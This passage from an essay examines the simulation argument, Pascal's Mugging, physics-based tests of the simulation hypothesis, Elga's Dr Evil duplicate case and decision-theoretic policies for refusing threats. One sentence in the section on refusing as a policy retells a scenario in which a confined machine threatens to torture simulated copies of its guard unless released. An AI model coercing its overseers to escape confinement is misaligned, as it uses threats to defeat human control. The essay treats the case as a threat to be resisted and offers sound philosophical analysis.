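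The physicist Sean Carroll used similar counting against the simulation argument itself in *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation* (2016). The argument relies on treating ourselves as typical observers. But if simulated worlds contain further simulated worlds, most worlds are at the lowest level, where nobody has the resources to simulate anyone. As *The View From Ground Level* summarizes the reasoning, we should expect to find ourselves there, yet the argument starts from the observation that our universe seems able to run simulations. In the example with 10,101 worlds, people in only 101 would be right to think their world could do so. Being able to run simulations would therefore be evidence against a deep hierarchy of worlds. Only seeming able to would be weaker evidence, because people at the lowest level might have the same impression and never get far enough to find out they were wrong.

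*The View From Ground Level* adds that a world at the lowest level would have to be strange, because it would have to prevent its people from building general-purpose computers and expanding them until they could simulate a world. But limited memory or an early shutdown would also prevent such a simulation, and neither would have to show in the laws of physics.

The person who finds the laboratory may also have only an appearance to go on, since the computers bleep but nobody can look inside and see any simulated people. Thomas sees no reason why simulated people should be much more likely than others to encounter such an appearance. Thomas also takes from Crawford the point that the finder is unlikely to live in one of the laboratory's simulations. Those simulations run inside the finder's world, so if the finder is simulated, the computer running that simulation is normally somewhere else.

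All this is consistent with Thomas's own inequality, even though finding quadrillions of simulations would make the expected ratio enormous. The discovery becomes part of the finder's evidence and is relevant to whether the finder is simulated, so the reference class must include only people who have found simulations in their world. The ratio in that smaller class need not be any higher than the ratio before the discovery.

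### Small chances of large ratios

Crawford's *Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument* (2013) tests the simulation argument's reasoning by applying it to freak observers. A freak observer, sometimes called a Boltzmann brain, is a mind that forms by chance in a quantum or thermodynamic fluctuation, without evolving or growing up. In a large enough universe, such observers might vastly outnumber ordinary people, and Crawford constructs a parallel argument that we are freak observers. Thomas agrees that similar arguments are available and leaves open whether we are more likely to be simulated or to be freak observers. But it can't be almost certain that we are simulated and also almost certain that we are freak observers, so at least one argument of this form must lead to a false conclusion or be outweighed by a stronger argument.

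This form of argument resembles Pascal's Mugging in that a tiny chance of a huge number can greatly raise an expected value. A one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion simulated people for every unsimulated one adds 1,000 to the expected ratio, just as a one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion deaths adds 1,000 to the expected deaths. Strong evidence against simulations would therefore make little difference to Thomas's conclusion as long as it left some small chance of a sufficiently large number. If that number could be 3↑↑↑↑3, and the complexity prior set its probability, no discovery about real computers would matter. Thomas insists that the actual numbers matter, and means those that known physics would allow. Without such a limit, the argument no longer depends on the evidence about computing that was supposed to distinguish it from ordinary scepticism.

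The large number plays a different role in the two arguments. In Thomas's argument, it raises a probability, which cannot exceed 1. Odds of 1,000 to 1 already give a credence of 0.999, and replacing the 1,000 with 3↑↑↑↑3 adds less than 0.001. In the mugging, the number measures the stakes, so every increase strengthens the case for paying. Someone who accepts Thomas's argument would have a credence close to 1 that we are simulated, but would know no more than before about whether the mugger speaks for a simulator.

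A large ratio of simulated to unsimulated people also affects credence only because each extra simulated person is someone we might be. If there are N simulated people for every unsimulated one, calibration gives any member of the reference class one chance in N + 1 of being unsimulated. The claim "I am unsimulated, and there are N simulated people for each person like me" therefore becomes less probable roughly in proportion to N. The complexity prior contains no such rule for the mugger's hostages, because one can suppose that they exist without supposing that one might have been among them. Hanson replies to the mugger that hardly anyone can be in a position to decide the fate of so many others. That reply would supply a similar rule, making it less probable that one has the power to save the hostages as their number grows.

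## The attempts to settle the question by physics

Several physicists have tried to show that our world cannot be a simulation, or to say what we would observe if it were one. Each argument depends on an assumption about the computer outside our world. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (Faizal, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) draws the boldest conclusion, calling the simulation hypothesis "logically impossible rather than merely implausible".

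### From unprovable truths to an uncomputable universe

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, breaks down at the centre of black holes and at the big bang. Many physicists therefore expect a deeper theory, quantum gravity, to explain how space and time arise. Faizal and colleagues treat this theory as a formal system, which is a finite list of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving consequences. They require the system to be consistent and able to express ordinary arithmetic.

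Three theorems of mathematical logic limit any such system. Kurt Gödel proved that it leaves some true statements unprovable and cannot prove its own consistency. Alfred Tarski proved that it cannot define truth for its own statements. Gregory Chaitin proved that, above a certain length, it can never show that a particular string of digits has no shorter program. (Faizal and colleagues state Chaitin's result too strongly, as if every sufficiently complex sentence were undecidable. A theory can prove "n = n" however complicated the number n is.)

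Similar limits appear in physics. For example, no method can decide for every system of many quantum particles whether it will settle into thermal equilibrium, though a method may work for many such systems.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Any computable theory of physics leaves some truths about the universe unprovable.
2. Those truths must still have a sufficient reason.
3. So nature must contain a further, "non-algorithmic" layer that makes them true.
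4. A simulation follows an algorithm, so it can reproduce only the computable part.
5. Our universe is therefore not a simulation.

Faizal and colleagues represent the extra layer by a truth predicate, which marks statements as true without deriving them. No program could generate the full list of axioms that govern it. The researchers hold that this predicate exists in nature just as the curved geometry of general relativity does.

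The third step is the weak one. Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, objects that it confuses what a theory can prove about a system with what the system can do. Redden's example is the Game of Life, a grid of square cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. All other cells are dead at the next step. A working computer can be built inside the grid under these rules, so no general method can tell whether a starting pattern will ever stabilize. Yet a laptop can run the game, because finding the next state only takes counting neighbours. If a pattern never stabilizes, the laptop keeps updating it and doesn't need a proof that the pattern will never stabilize.

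Undecidability would prevent a simulation only if nature solved an undecidable problem to get from one state to the next. Computer scientists call this ability hypercomputation, and Redden points out that nobody has shown that any physical process has it.

Faizal and colleagues count undecidable phenomena in physics as empirical support for the extra layer, but simulated physicists could prove the same undecidability theorems about their own world. The Game of Life, which is only a program, has undecidable questions of this kind. This objection seems decisive against the argument as it stands.

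The four physicists returned to the subject in *Reply to “Discussion on the Faizal-Krauss-Shabir-Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything”* (2026), which answers a different comment and does not mention Redden's. They say that the unprovable truths belong to nature and do not depend on human minds. They also argue that reality must either contain non-algorithmic truths as well as computable ones or be inconsistent, which they consider untenable. But the Game of Life is consistent and runs entirely on computable rules, even though no single formal theory can prove every truth about it, and the same might be true of our universe.

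Even if nature performed hypercomputation, this would rule out only simulators whose computers can do no more than a Turing machine, and only if they had to reproduce our physics completely. All the measurements people will ever record form a finite list of digits, and for any finite list there is a program that prints it. An ancestor simulation could therefore show its inhabitants everything they would have observed without reproducing the hypercomputation.

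### Worlds that simulate themselves

Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, starts from the opposite assumption, that a Turing machine could calculate how a universe develops, which is one version of the physical Church-Turing thesis. Wolpert also assumes that a universe contains a computer able to run any program, and calls this the reverse thesis. Neither assumption has to be true of our universe.

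If a world is computable, some program calculates its future. A computer that can run any program can run that one, so any world containing such a computer can simulate any computable world.

A world that satisfies both assumptions can even simulate itself. This looks impossible, because the computer would have to simulate itself simulating itself, and so on without end. Wolpert's solution uses a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which guarantees that a program can work with its own complete text as data. Let w be the starting state of everything outside the computer, p the program loaded into it, and g(t, w, p) the state of the whole universe, computer included, at time t. For any chosen t there is a program p such that

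output of p, given w = g(t, w, p).

Suppose you start such a program on a laptop on Monday to calculate the state of the universe at noon on Tuesday. The laptop will still be running the program at noon, so its unfinished calculation is part of the state it has to calculate. This doesn't lead to an endless regress, because the program only has to work out how far the laptop had got by noon, and it can take until Friday to do so.

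Wolpert concludes that we might live in a simulation that we ourselves are running, in which case there would be two identical instances of us, both equally real. He represents simulated worlds as a graph with an arrow from each world to every world it can simulate, rather than as the usual stack of levels with an unsimulated one at the bottom. Self-simulation adds arrows that lead back to the world they started from.

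These results concern what is mathematically possible. Wolpert's computer can always add more memory, and the proofs do not establish whether any known physical law would allow that. They also do not cover worlds whose computers are more powerful than Turing machines.

### Looking for a grid

An experimental approach starts from simulations that physicists already run to study the force that holds atomic nuclei together. These simulations replace continuous space with a grid of points and cover regions only a few femtometres across (a femtometre, 10⁻¹⁵ metres, is roughly the size of a proton). In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) imagine this method extended to cells, people and eventually a universe, and ask what the inhabitants of that universe might notice.

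They assume that the simulators use a cubic grid and make no corrections for the errors it causes. On such a grid, a particle's energy depends slightly on its direction of travel. For a massless particle such as a photon, with momentum components k₁, k₂ and k₃ along the axes and grid spacing b, the energy E satisfies

sinh²(bE/2) = sin²(bk₁/2) + sin²(bk₂/2) + sin²(bk₃/2),

in units that set the speed of light and the reduced Planck constant to 1. When the momentum is small compared with 1/b, this is almost exactly the usual rule that energy equals momentum, whatever the direction. At a momentum of 1/b, the energy is about 0.925/b along an axis of the grid and 0.950/b along the diagonal of a cube, a difference of nearly 3%. At a hundredth of that momentum, the difference is only about three parts in a million. Evidence of a grid would therefore be easiest to find in the most energetic particles.

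Cosmic rays reach energies of about 10²⁰ electronvolts. A cubic grid with spacing b cannot carry particles with energies much above 1/b, so b can be at most about 10⁻²⁷ metres. If the spacing is close to that limit, the most energetic cosmic rays should arrive unevenly across the sky, in a pattern that reflects the grid's axes. Precise measurements of the magnetism of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron, give a limit nearly 3,000 times weaker.

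A much finer grid would escape this test, because protons energetic enough to reveal it lose energy by colliding with the faint radiation left over from the big bang. Beane and colleagues put the threshold for this loss at 6 × 10²⁰ electronvolts, while Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, put it near 5 × 10¹⁹.

The test thus counts against simulators who use a fairly coarse cubic grid and leave its errors uncorrected. Beane and colleagues admit that these errors are so easy to correct that probably only the very earliest simulations would leave them in. Simulators would be even harder to detect if they could edit out anomalies, as Bostrom suggests. A cubic pattern in the sky would be remarkable evidence of a simulation, but not proof, because space might have a grid-like structure that nobody programmed.

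Suppose someone thinks there is a one in three chance that we are simulated, and a tenth of that probability goes to simulations with a grid so coarse that we would have noticed it. Ruling those out leaves 0.3 for the other simulations and 0.667 for an unsimulated world, so the probability that we are simulated falls from 33% to 0.3/0.967, or about 31%.

### The energy bill

Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, asks how much energy a simulation would take. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the present temperature of empty space, this is about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules. Physics also limits how many bits a region can hold. For a sphere of radius R that contains energy E, the maximum is

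I = 2πER / (ħc ln 2),

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c the speed of light. Multiplying the two figures gives the minimum energy needed to store a complete description of the region.

| What the simulation covers | Smallest detail | Information | Energy to store it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ bits | 8.9 × 10¹⁰¹ J |
| The Earth in full detail | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ bits | 2.6 × 10⁵² J |
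| The Earth in less detail | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ m | 1.7 × 10⁵¹ bits | 4.3 × 10²⁸ J |

The visible universe contains about 2.7 × 10⁷¹ joules, far too little to store a full description of itself. This is consistent with Wolpert's work, because his self-simulating worlds have unlimited memory and he allows "universe" to mean a simplified part of one. Storing the Earth in full detail would take roughly the energy contained in all the stars of a globular cluster, a dense group of hundreds of thousands of stars.

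For the last row of the table, Vazza sets the simulation's level of detail by the most energetic neutrinos that physicists have detected. Neutrinos pass through the Earth, so Vazza reasons that a simulation must represent the planet's interior finely enough to carry them. Storing this description would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes, which an advanced civilization might manage.

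Running the simulation is much harder. A neutrino crosses the smallest detail in 4.1 × 10⁻³² seconds, so the program has to update every bit about 2.4 × 10³¹ times for each simulated second. Even a black hole used as a computer, the fastest that known physics seems to allow, could perform at most about 5.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per bit per second, so each simulated second would take at least 1.3 million years. (Vazza's paper gives 14 million, but its figure in seconds converts to the lower number.) People inside would not notice the delay, but simulating one year would take about 3,000 times the present age of the universe. Dividing the work among many processors does not help, because they have to share the same energy.

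Most of this computation comes from the time step. Vazza also considers a step of 10⁻²⁰ seconds, about the shortest interval anyone has measured directly. Simulating one second would then take up to about three hours, but the computer would still need as much power as a quasar or a collision between galaxy clusters releases.

The larger question is whether simulators would have to compute the Earth's interior at all. One second of Vazza's less detailed Earth requires about 4 × 10⁸² operations, while Bostrom estimates around 10³⁶ for the entire mental history of humanity. The figures differ so much because Bostrom assumes that simulators would compute brains and fill in the surroundings only where somebody might notice.

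Edge and Brown (2026) made this objection in a commentary on Vazza's paper. Their own account of it, Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, argues that a simulation has to produce coherent experiences, much as a video game draws only what the player can see. They also quote Bostrom's FAQ, which says that critiques like Vazza's "miss the point".

Vazza partly anticipated this, conceding that the calculation would not apply to a simulation of one person's brain. But Vazza expects that if many people shared a world and performed experiments in it, keeping their results consistent would soon require a detailed model of the whole planet. Edge and Brown reply that Vazza asserts this without showing it. They have a point, because Vazza already lets the simulators feed astronomers fake data about the rest of the universe. Simulators who can fake the light of a distant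 galaxy can presumably fake the occasional signal in a neutrino detector without tracking the neutrinos that go undetected.

Keeping fake results consistent would still take some computation, and Edge and Brown do not calculate how much. Vazza's figures are therefore strong evidence against simulators with our physics who compute the whole Earth in fine detail, but they hardly bear on simulators who compute only what people notice. Vazza (2026) stood by the result in a social media post.

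### Whether any test could settle it

Popular articles had earlier announced that work by the physicists Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin proved we do not live in a simulation. The two had studied a quantum system that is extremely hard to compute. According to Simulism, simulating a few hundred electrons would require a memory with more atoms than the observable universe contains. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson answered in *Because you asked* that the simulation hypothesis had not been falsified and "remains unfalsifiable".

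The simulation hypothesis in general cannot be falsified, though some versions of it can. The version in which our world is simulated on a coarse, uncorrected grid makes predictions that could turn out to be false. The bare claim that some computer runs our world makes none, because it does not specify what the computer is like or how much its owners hide. Wolpert argues that if a Turing machine could calculate everything we can measure, no experiment can rule out that one does.

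Another proposal is to simulate universes ourselves and see what happens in them. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) considers whether intelligent life would appear in such a simulation and try to simulate a universe of its own, but states that the outcomes it discusses would be inconclusive.

The obstacle may be one of principle. *A Relative Church-Turing-Deutsch Thesis from Special Relativity and Undecidability* (2022) conjectures that proving our universe is a simulation is an undecidable problem. Even if that is correct, there could still be strong evidence. Beane and colleagues mention a suggestion by the physicists Stephen Hsu and Anthony Zee that a creator could have left a message in the radiation from the big bang. A long, intelligible message there would be strong evidence that somebody had arranged it, but finding none would show very little, since most simulators might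 not want to write to us.

### A mugger with other laws

No civilization with our physics could hold the mugger's 3↑↑↑↑3 hostages. Even if Vazza's calculation were entirely right, it would therefore rule out only simulators who could never have carried out the threat.

Ruling out simulators with our physics could make the mugger's outside world more probable. Suppose someone has a credence of 1/3 that we are simulated. They give 99% of that to simulators with our physics and 1% to simulators with unlimited computing power, which therefore start at 1/300. If Vazza then convinces them that simulators with our physics are impossible, they are left with 1/300 for unlimited simulators and 200/300 for no simulators. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 1/201 and 200/201. Their credence that we are simulated falls from 1/3 to 1/201, but their credence in a world that could hold the mugger's hostages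 rises from 1/300 to 1/201.

Vazza accepts that the result depends on the outside having physics like ours. To explore other physics, Vazza generated a million imaginary universes that kept our equations but varied six constants, including the speed of light and the strength of gravity, across 40 powers of ten. In many of them, a computer could simulate the less detailed Earth in real time with modest power. Vazza did not ask whether those universes could contain stars or living things. Vazza thinks no test is possible, even in theory, if the outside has entirely different laws, and compares us to conscious characters in the video game *Pac-Man*, who could never work out from their maze that our world has gravity or a third dimension.

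Vopson and Moreno, two critics of Faizal and colleagues, similarly object in Popular Science's *Why we (probably) aren’t living in a computer simulation* that such proofs only calculate the resources a simulation would need under our own rules. This objection fits Vazza's argument better than Faizal and colleagues' argument, because the latter relies on Gödel's theorems, which do not depend on the laws of physics. But the mugger can avoid the Gödel argument too, by saying that the outside computer is more powerful than any Turing machine. He can answer the search for a grid by saying that the simulators use a finer one, or none at all.

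Wolpert's results imply that a world with an unlimited computer could run ours and any finite number of hostages as well. But they show only that such a world is mathematically possible, not how probable it is, so they give the mugger little help. Wolpert adds that nobody can spread credence evenly over all computable universes, because there are infinitely many of them and equal probabilities would add up to either zero or infinity, never one. The complexity prior avoids this problem, but it does not rule out a world with unlimited memory.

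## Dr Evil and his duplicate

Someone can gain power over a person's copies without a computer outside our world. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), the philosopher Adam Elga imagines captors on Earth who threaten an exact duplicate of the man they want to stop.

Dr Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, preparing to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth, when he receives a letter from the Philosophy Defense Force. The letter, which doesn't address him by name, says that the Force has just created a duplicate of Dr Evil, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup has exactly the same experiences as Dr Evil, so both are reading the letter. The Force will treat Dup well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him if he doesn't. Dr Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages.

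Dr Evil doesn't care about duplicates, so before the letter came he would have said that Dup's fate gave him no reason to surrender. Elga argues that he can't say this afterwards, because he no longer knows that he isn't Dup. He remembers growing up as an evil mastermind, but Dup seems to remember it too.

Elga compares Dr Evil to O'Leary, who spends a night locked in the boot of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first awakening. When he wakes at 1:00, he can't tell what time it is, because he would remember no earlier awakening at either time. Similarly, Dr Evil can still trust his memories as a record of Dr Evil's life, but he can't tell from them whether he is the one who lived it or the duplicate.

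### From doubt to equal credence

Someone who is unsure which of two people he is must still decide how likely each possibility is. Elga defends an indifference principle that assigns the two possibilities equal credence, but only if both people are in the same possible world and have indistinguishable experiences. Bostrom's bland indifference principle is broader and also covers people with different experiences. Elga's principle does not require anyone to take seriously the possibility that they are a brain in a vat in some other possible world, because it does not apply across worlds.

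To argue for the principle, Elga replaces Dr Evil with a man called Al and drops the threat. Researchers duplicate Al while he sleeps, and in the morning Al and the duplicate wake up with indistinguishable experiences. Al knew the plan in advance. A second version adds a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads, which the researchers toss during the night. They duplicate Al however it lands, so the coin should make no difference to how confident the person waking up is that he is Al. Call that credence a. Elga makes three claims about his credence in heads:

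1. It is 0.1, because he knows the chance and has learned nothing about the result.
2. It would still be 0.1 if he found out that he was Al.
3. It would still be 0.1 if he found out that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

The first two claims make the coin independent of who he is. He therefore gives a credence of 0.1a to "heads, and I am Al" and 0.9(1 − a) to "tails, and I am the duplicate". The third claim then requires

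0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)) = 0.1,

which is true only if a = 1/2.

Elga supports the third claim, which is the controversial one, with another case called Coma. The researchers toss the coin and duplicate Al as before, but they let only Al wake up if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes up knows that one of the two combinations in the third claim is true. Elga holds that this person has still learned nothing about the coin, because he always knew that somebody would wake up with these experiences. His memories of being Al don't show that he is Al and survived the toss, because the duplicate would have the same memories, and nine times out of ten the duplicate is the one who wakes up.

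The same reasoning applies to Dr Evil. Let p be his credence that he is Dup, T how much worse torture would be for him than good treatment, and V how much he values his plans. If he is Dup, surrendering gains him T, and if he is Dr Evil, it costs him V. So he should surrender if

p × T > (1 − p) × V.

With p at one half, he should surrender if torture would be worse for him than giving up his plans.

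### Objections to one half

In *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (2021), Azhar, Guth and Namjoo argue that the defence of the third claim is circular. On their account, the person who wakes up in Coma no longer knows who he is and has learned that his identity depends on the coin. If he started out 90% confident that he would be Al, his credence in heads should rise from 0.1 to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09), or one half. It stays at 0.1 only if he began with equal credence in being Al and being the duplicate, and that equality is what Elga set out to prove.

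Azhar and colleagues still think that equal credence is a reasonable default for someone with no reason to favour either possibility, and that Dr Evil should surrender if he fears torture enough. Elga told them by email that the third claim could be an undefended premise, provided it is plausible on its own. They agree that this would avoid circular reasoning, but they don't find the claim plausible on its own.

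Expected frequencies give it some support. If researchers ran the Coma experiment on 1,000 people, about 900 of those who woke up would be duplicates. If everyone who woke up accepted an even bet on heads, about 100 would win and 900 would lose. Any of them could object that these totals do not show whether they are the original or a duplicate. But to be more than about 10% confident of heads, they would need a reason to think they were luckier than the others, and nothing in their experience gives them one.

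In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) accepts that the two possibilities deserve the same treatment, but denies that each must have a credence of exactly one half. A roulette player has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same definite probability, but nobody has a comparable reason to give a precise probability for a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks that Al's ignorance about who he is resembles the second case, and that a range of credences, such as 0.2 to 0.8, therefore suits him better than a single number. Al can favour neither possibility by applying the same range to being Al and to being the duplicate.

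On this view, Al's credence in heads can become vague when he wakes up in Coma. Weatherson compares him to Jane, whose neighbour Mack rolls a die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane knows nothing about the horses. When she hears that Mack has won, she learns that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won. She had a precise credence about the die but has none about the race, and the two questions now have the same answer. In the same way, Al learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al.

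This reply may not help Dr Evil much. If his credence in being Dup runs from 0.2 to 0.8, surrendering is better throughout the range if torture would be more than four times as bad for him as losing his plans. He could feel safe in refusing only if the range went down almost to zero. Weatherson allows ranges as wide as 0 to 1, but then Dr Evil's credences don't help him decide at all.

Weatherson also argues that the principle fails when there are infinitely many duplicates. Suppose Dr Evil has made infinitely many duplicates of Morgan, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each lives forever but loses her memories every fifty years. Each Morgan has her serial number written on her left leg and the number of times she has lost her memories on her right leg, both in invisible ink. If a Morgan learned that the number on her left leg was 57, only finitely many of the possible numbers on her right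 leg would be 57 or less, and infinitely many would be larger. If she gave each possibility equal credence, she would be certain that the number on her right leg was larger. But if she learned the number on her right leg first, she would be just as certain that the number on her left leg was larger.

In another of Weatherson's cases, the number of duplicates is finite but has no upper limit. Dr Evil rolls a die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on 6. Otherwise he releases Odysseus, makes two duplicates of him as he was when he came in, and tells them the same story. He rolls again, and either tortures both or makes two duplicates of each, and so on until a 6 comes up. Each Odysseus has a one in six chance of being tortured on the next roll. Yet whenever the 6 comes up, more than half of all the Odysseuses are tortured (one out of one, two out of three, four out of seven, and so on). Giving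 equal credence to being each Odysseus therefore seems to put the chance of torture above one half.

These are problems for a principle meant to hold without exception, but they don't obviously affect a man who knows that he has exactly one duplicate. Even Odysseus's problem disappears if Dr Evil must stop after some fixed number of rolls, because the last and largest group might then go free.

### One among n copies

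Elga's principle extends easily to larger numbers. If someone is sure that there are n copies with the same evidence, equal credence gives a probability of 1/(n + 1) to being the original. If they believe the report of the copies only to degree c, then

P(original) = (1 − c) + c / (n + 1),

because they are certainly the original if the report is false.

| Number of copies | Credence in the report | Credence in being the original |
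|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 1% | 99.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 99.000001% |

Someone who gives the report a credence of 1% can be at most 1% confident of being a copy, however many copies the report mentions. At that confidence, surrender would be worthwhile for Dr Evil only if torture were at least about 99 times as bad as losing his plans.

However, the conclusion depends on what the 1% means. In the table, it is the reader's credence after taking everything into account, including the chance of being a copy. If the reader instead reasons, "If I am the original, there is a 1% chance that somebody has made a million copies of me," then Thomas's inequality applies. The expected number of copies, given that the reader is the original, is 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, so the odds of being a copy are at least 10,000 to 1. The reader should be about 99.99%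 confident of being a copy, and just as confident that the report is true.

The second calculation is the right one if the 1% comes from experience with such letters. Suppose 100 villains have received letters like this and one letter was true. Its recipient had a million copies, who read it too. The readers are 100 originals and a million copies, so a reader who can't tell which they are should expect to be a copy. To keep an overall credence of 1%, a reader would have to think the chance that the copies exist, given that the reader is an original, is only about one in 99 million. Elga's principle doesn't determine which figure to start from, because it covers how to divide credence among people within a world, not among worlds.

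The number of copies can matter even when nobody makes a threat. Elga repeats a story by the philosopher Hartry Field about a maintenance man who, while dusting brains in vats, notices that they are all receiving signals from a program labelled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If he believes that many of the brains have exactly his experiences, he should be confident that he is one of them. Thomas allows that finding a laboratory full of simulations also becomes harder to assess if they contain duplicates of the finder.

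Dr Evil could use the same arithmetic to defend himself. Suppose he has already filled his battlestation with 200 brains in vats that share his experiences, and has arranged for each to be tortured if it surrenders. When the letter arrives, the chance that he is Dup is only 1 in 202, and he is almost certainly one of the brains, so he should refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with another 2,000 duplicates of its own, which would make surrender the safer choice again, and Dr Evil could then add millions. Elga accepts that the principle has this consequence, but is uncomfortable that the fate of the Earth could depend on a "brain race".

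### When the mugger threatens his listener's copies

Dr Evil has far better evidence than the mugger's victim. The Force never misleads anyone, whereas the only reason to believe in the mugger's 3↑↑↑↑3 hostages is his word. The hostages are also strangers, so the mugger's threat works only on someone who cares about them, while Dr Evil fears for himself. Extra duplicates can make Dr Evil more confident that he is in danger, but the worst he faces is still the torture of one person.

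The mugger could borrow the Force's method. He could tell his listener that he has made 3↑↑↑↑3 copies of the listener, that the listener is almost certainly one of them, and that he will torture every copy that refuses to pay. The listener would know that one possible victim, himself, exists, but he would have only the mugger's word that he is a copy and that the mugger can hurt him.

Suppose the listener cares only about himself, would give ten million dollars to avoid the torture, and has an overall credence of one in a trillion in the mugger's story. His expected loss from refusing is at most a thousandth of a cent, so he should keep his five dollars. Threatening more copies doesn't raise this loss. If the listener cares about the other copies as much as himself, the stakes again grow with their number, but whether he should care about them that much is a separate moral question.

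The number of copies also matters again if one in a trillion is the listener's credence that the copies exist, assuming that he is the original. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by a trillionth leaves it practically unchanged, so he would have to be almost certain that he was a copy in the mugger's power. That is hard to accept, because any stranger could then convince him of almost anything about his own situation. A second stranger could convince him of the opposite by claiming to have made even more copies and threatening to torture those that pay. It would be more sensible for him to lower the one-in-a-trillion credence as the claimed number of copies grows.

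### Refusing as a policy

In a 2010 variant by Stuart Armstrong, which the blog essay *The Hour I First Believed* retells, a confined machine threatens to torture a million conscious copies of its guard unless the guard lets it out. A common reply, as with the original mugger, is to adopt a policy of refusing all threats.

Before the letter came, Dr Evil would have wanted a policy of refusing any demand of this kind, because he was sure he was the original and didn't care about duplicates. Only after reading the letter does he have a selfish reason to surrender. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) proposes dealing with such reversals by finding the best overall policy, which assigns an action to every observation a person might make, and then following it whatever one observes. In its example, a blackmailer can deploy a virus and demand payment. The best policy is to refuse, so a person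 who follows it refuses even after the virus is out.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, reach a similar result by asking which output of one's own decision procedure would have the best consequences. In their example, a woman and her perfect psychological twin sit in separate rooms and must each choose whether to cooperate. They get a million dollars each if both cooperate and a thousand each if neither does. If only one cooperates, she gets nothing and the other gets $1,001,000. Neither can influence the other, but they reason identically and so will choose alike, which makes cooperating better for both. Yudkowsky and Soares treat an accurate predictor in the same way, because the predictor's model of a person works like a twin. A blackmailer who relies on such a prediction is unlikely to threaten someone who would refuse. They think people can reason this way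 without having committed themselves in advance.

The Force can predict Dr Evil very well by watching Dup, but it would need to predict him before deciding to make Dup. Suppose that Dr Evil, choosing a policy in advance, considers Dup's torture 50 times as bad as losing his plans, and that the Force threatens everyone it expects to surrender. He is then certain to lose his plans if he adopts a policy of surrendering, so a policy of refusing is better if it reduces the chance of a threat to less than one in 50.

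The policy has weak points. The Force could announce first that it will threaten and torture regardless of anyone's policy. The advantage then goes to whoever makes their commitment known earlier. The Force might also misjudge how he would respond. A man who is already holding the letter knows his policy has failed to prevent the threat. If he is Dup, refusing means undergoing torture to protect the plans of a man on the moon, although he would never have existed without the threat.

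With the original mugger, the loss from a genuine threat would be 3↑↑↑↑3 lives instead of 50 times the value of Dr Evil's plans. By the same calculation, refusing is better only if genuine threats against people who refuse are almost unimaginably rare. The complexity prior does not make them that rare, because describing a simulator who ignores everyone's policies does not take a very long program.

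## Whether simulated people and their copies count

The mugger's threat to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 simulated people matters only if those people would have experiences and if killing more of them would be worse. Dr Evil could ignore both questions because his duplicate presumably had a biological brain and he feared only for himself.

### What a program has to copy

Bostrom assumes only as much substrate-independence as the simulation argument needs. The assumption is that a computer would in fact be conscious if it ran a program that copied the brain's processing down to about the level of synapses. This doesn't have to be a necessary truth, and it doesn't imply that every program that behaves like a human being is conscious. Chemicals that work on a smaller scale, such as neurotransmitters, clearly affect thought and learning, but Bostrom assumes that they affect experience only by changing the brain's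 computation. If two brains can't differ in experience without differing in how their synapses fire, a program can leave out any finer detail.

The best-known argument for substrate-independence is a thought experiment by Chalmers, which Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* retells. Scientists replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. The person keeps talking and acting as before. If silicon could not support experience, the person's experience would have to fade or disappear while they sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. This is hard to believe, but not impossible. Anyone who thinks experience depends on something the chips lack, such as metabolism, can accept that people might be wrong about their own experience in this way.

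*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, found tentative support for the view that digital minds are possible in principle. Participants cited gradual replacement as one reason for this view, but noted that experience might require biological material, or that a theory nobody has thought of yet might rule digital minds out.

### Storms, calculators and kidneys

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to drench us, and asked why a simulation of understanding should understand anything. He also imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to send out in reply to those he receives. The replies are fluent, but the man understands none of them. Searle argued that running a program is never enough for thinking, because the same program could run on a system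 of water pipes, and a thinking machine needs causal powers like those of a brain. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) points out that a simulation keeps the abstract pattern of a thing and discards its material. A hurricane consists of moving air and water, so a simulated one is not a hurricane. But a simulated calculator that answers "4" to "2 + 2" has really done the sum, and digital money is real money. Whether a simulated brain has experiences depends on whether minds are more like hurricanes or like calculators. Searle's storm example "simply assumes an answer" to that question, and the calculator example doesn't settle it either.

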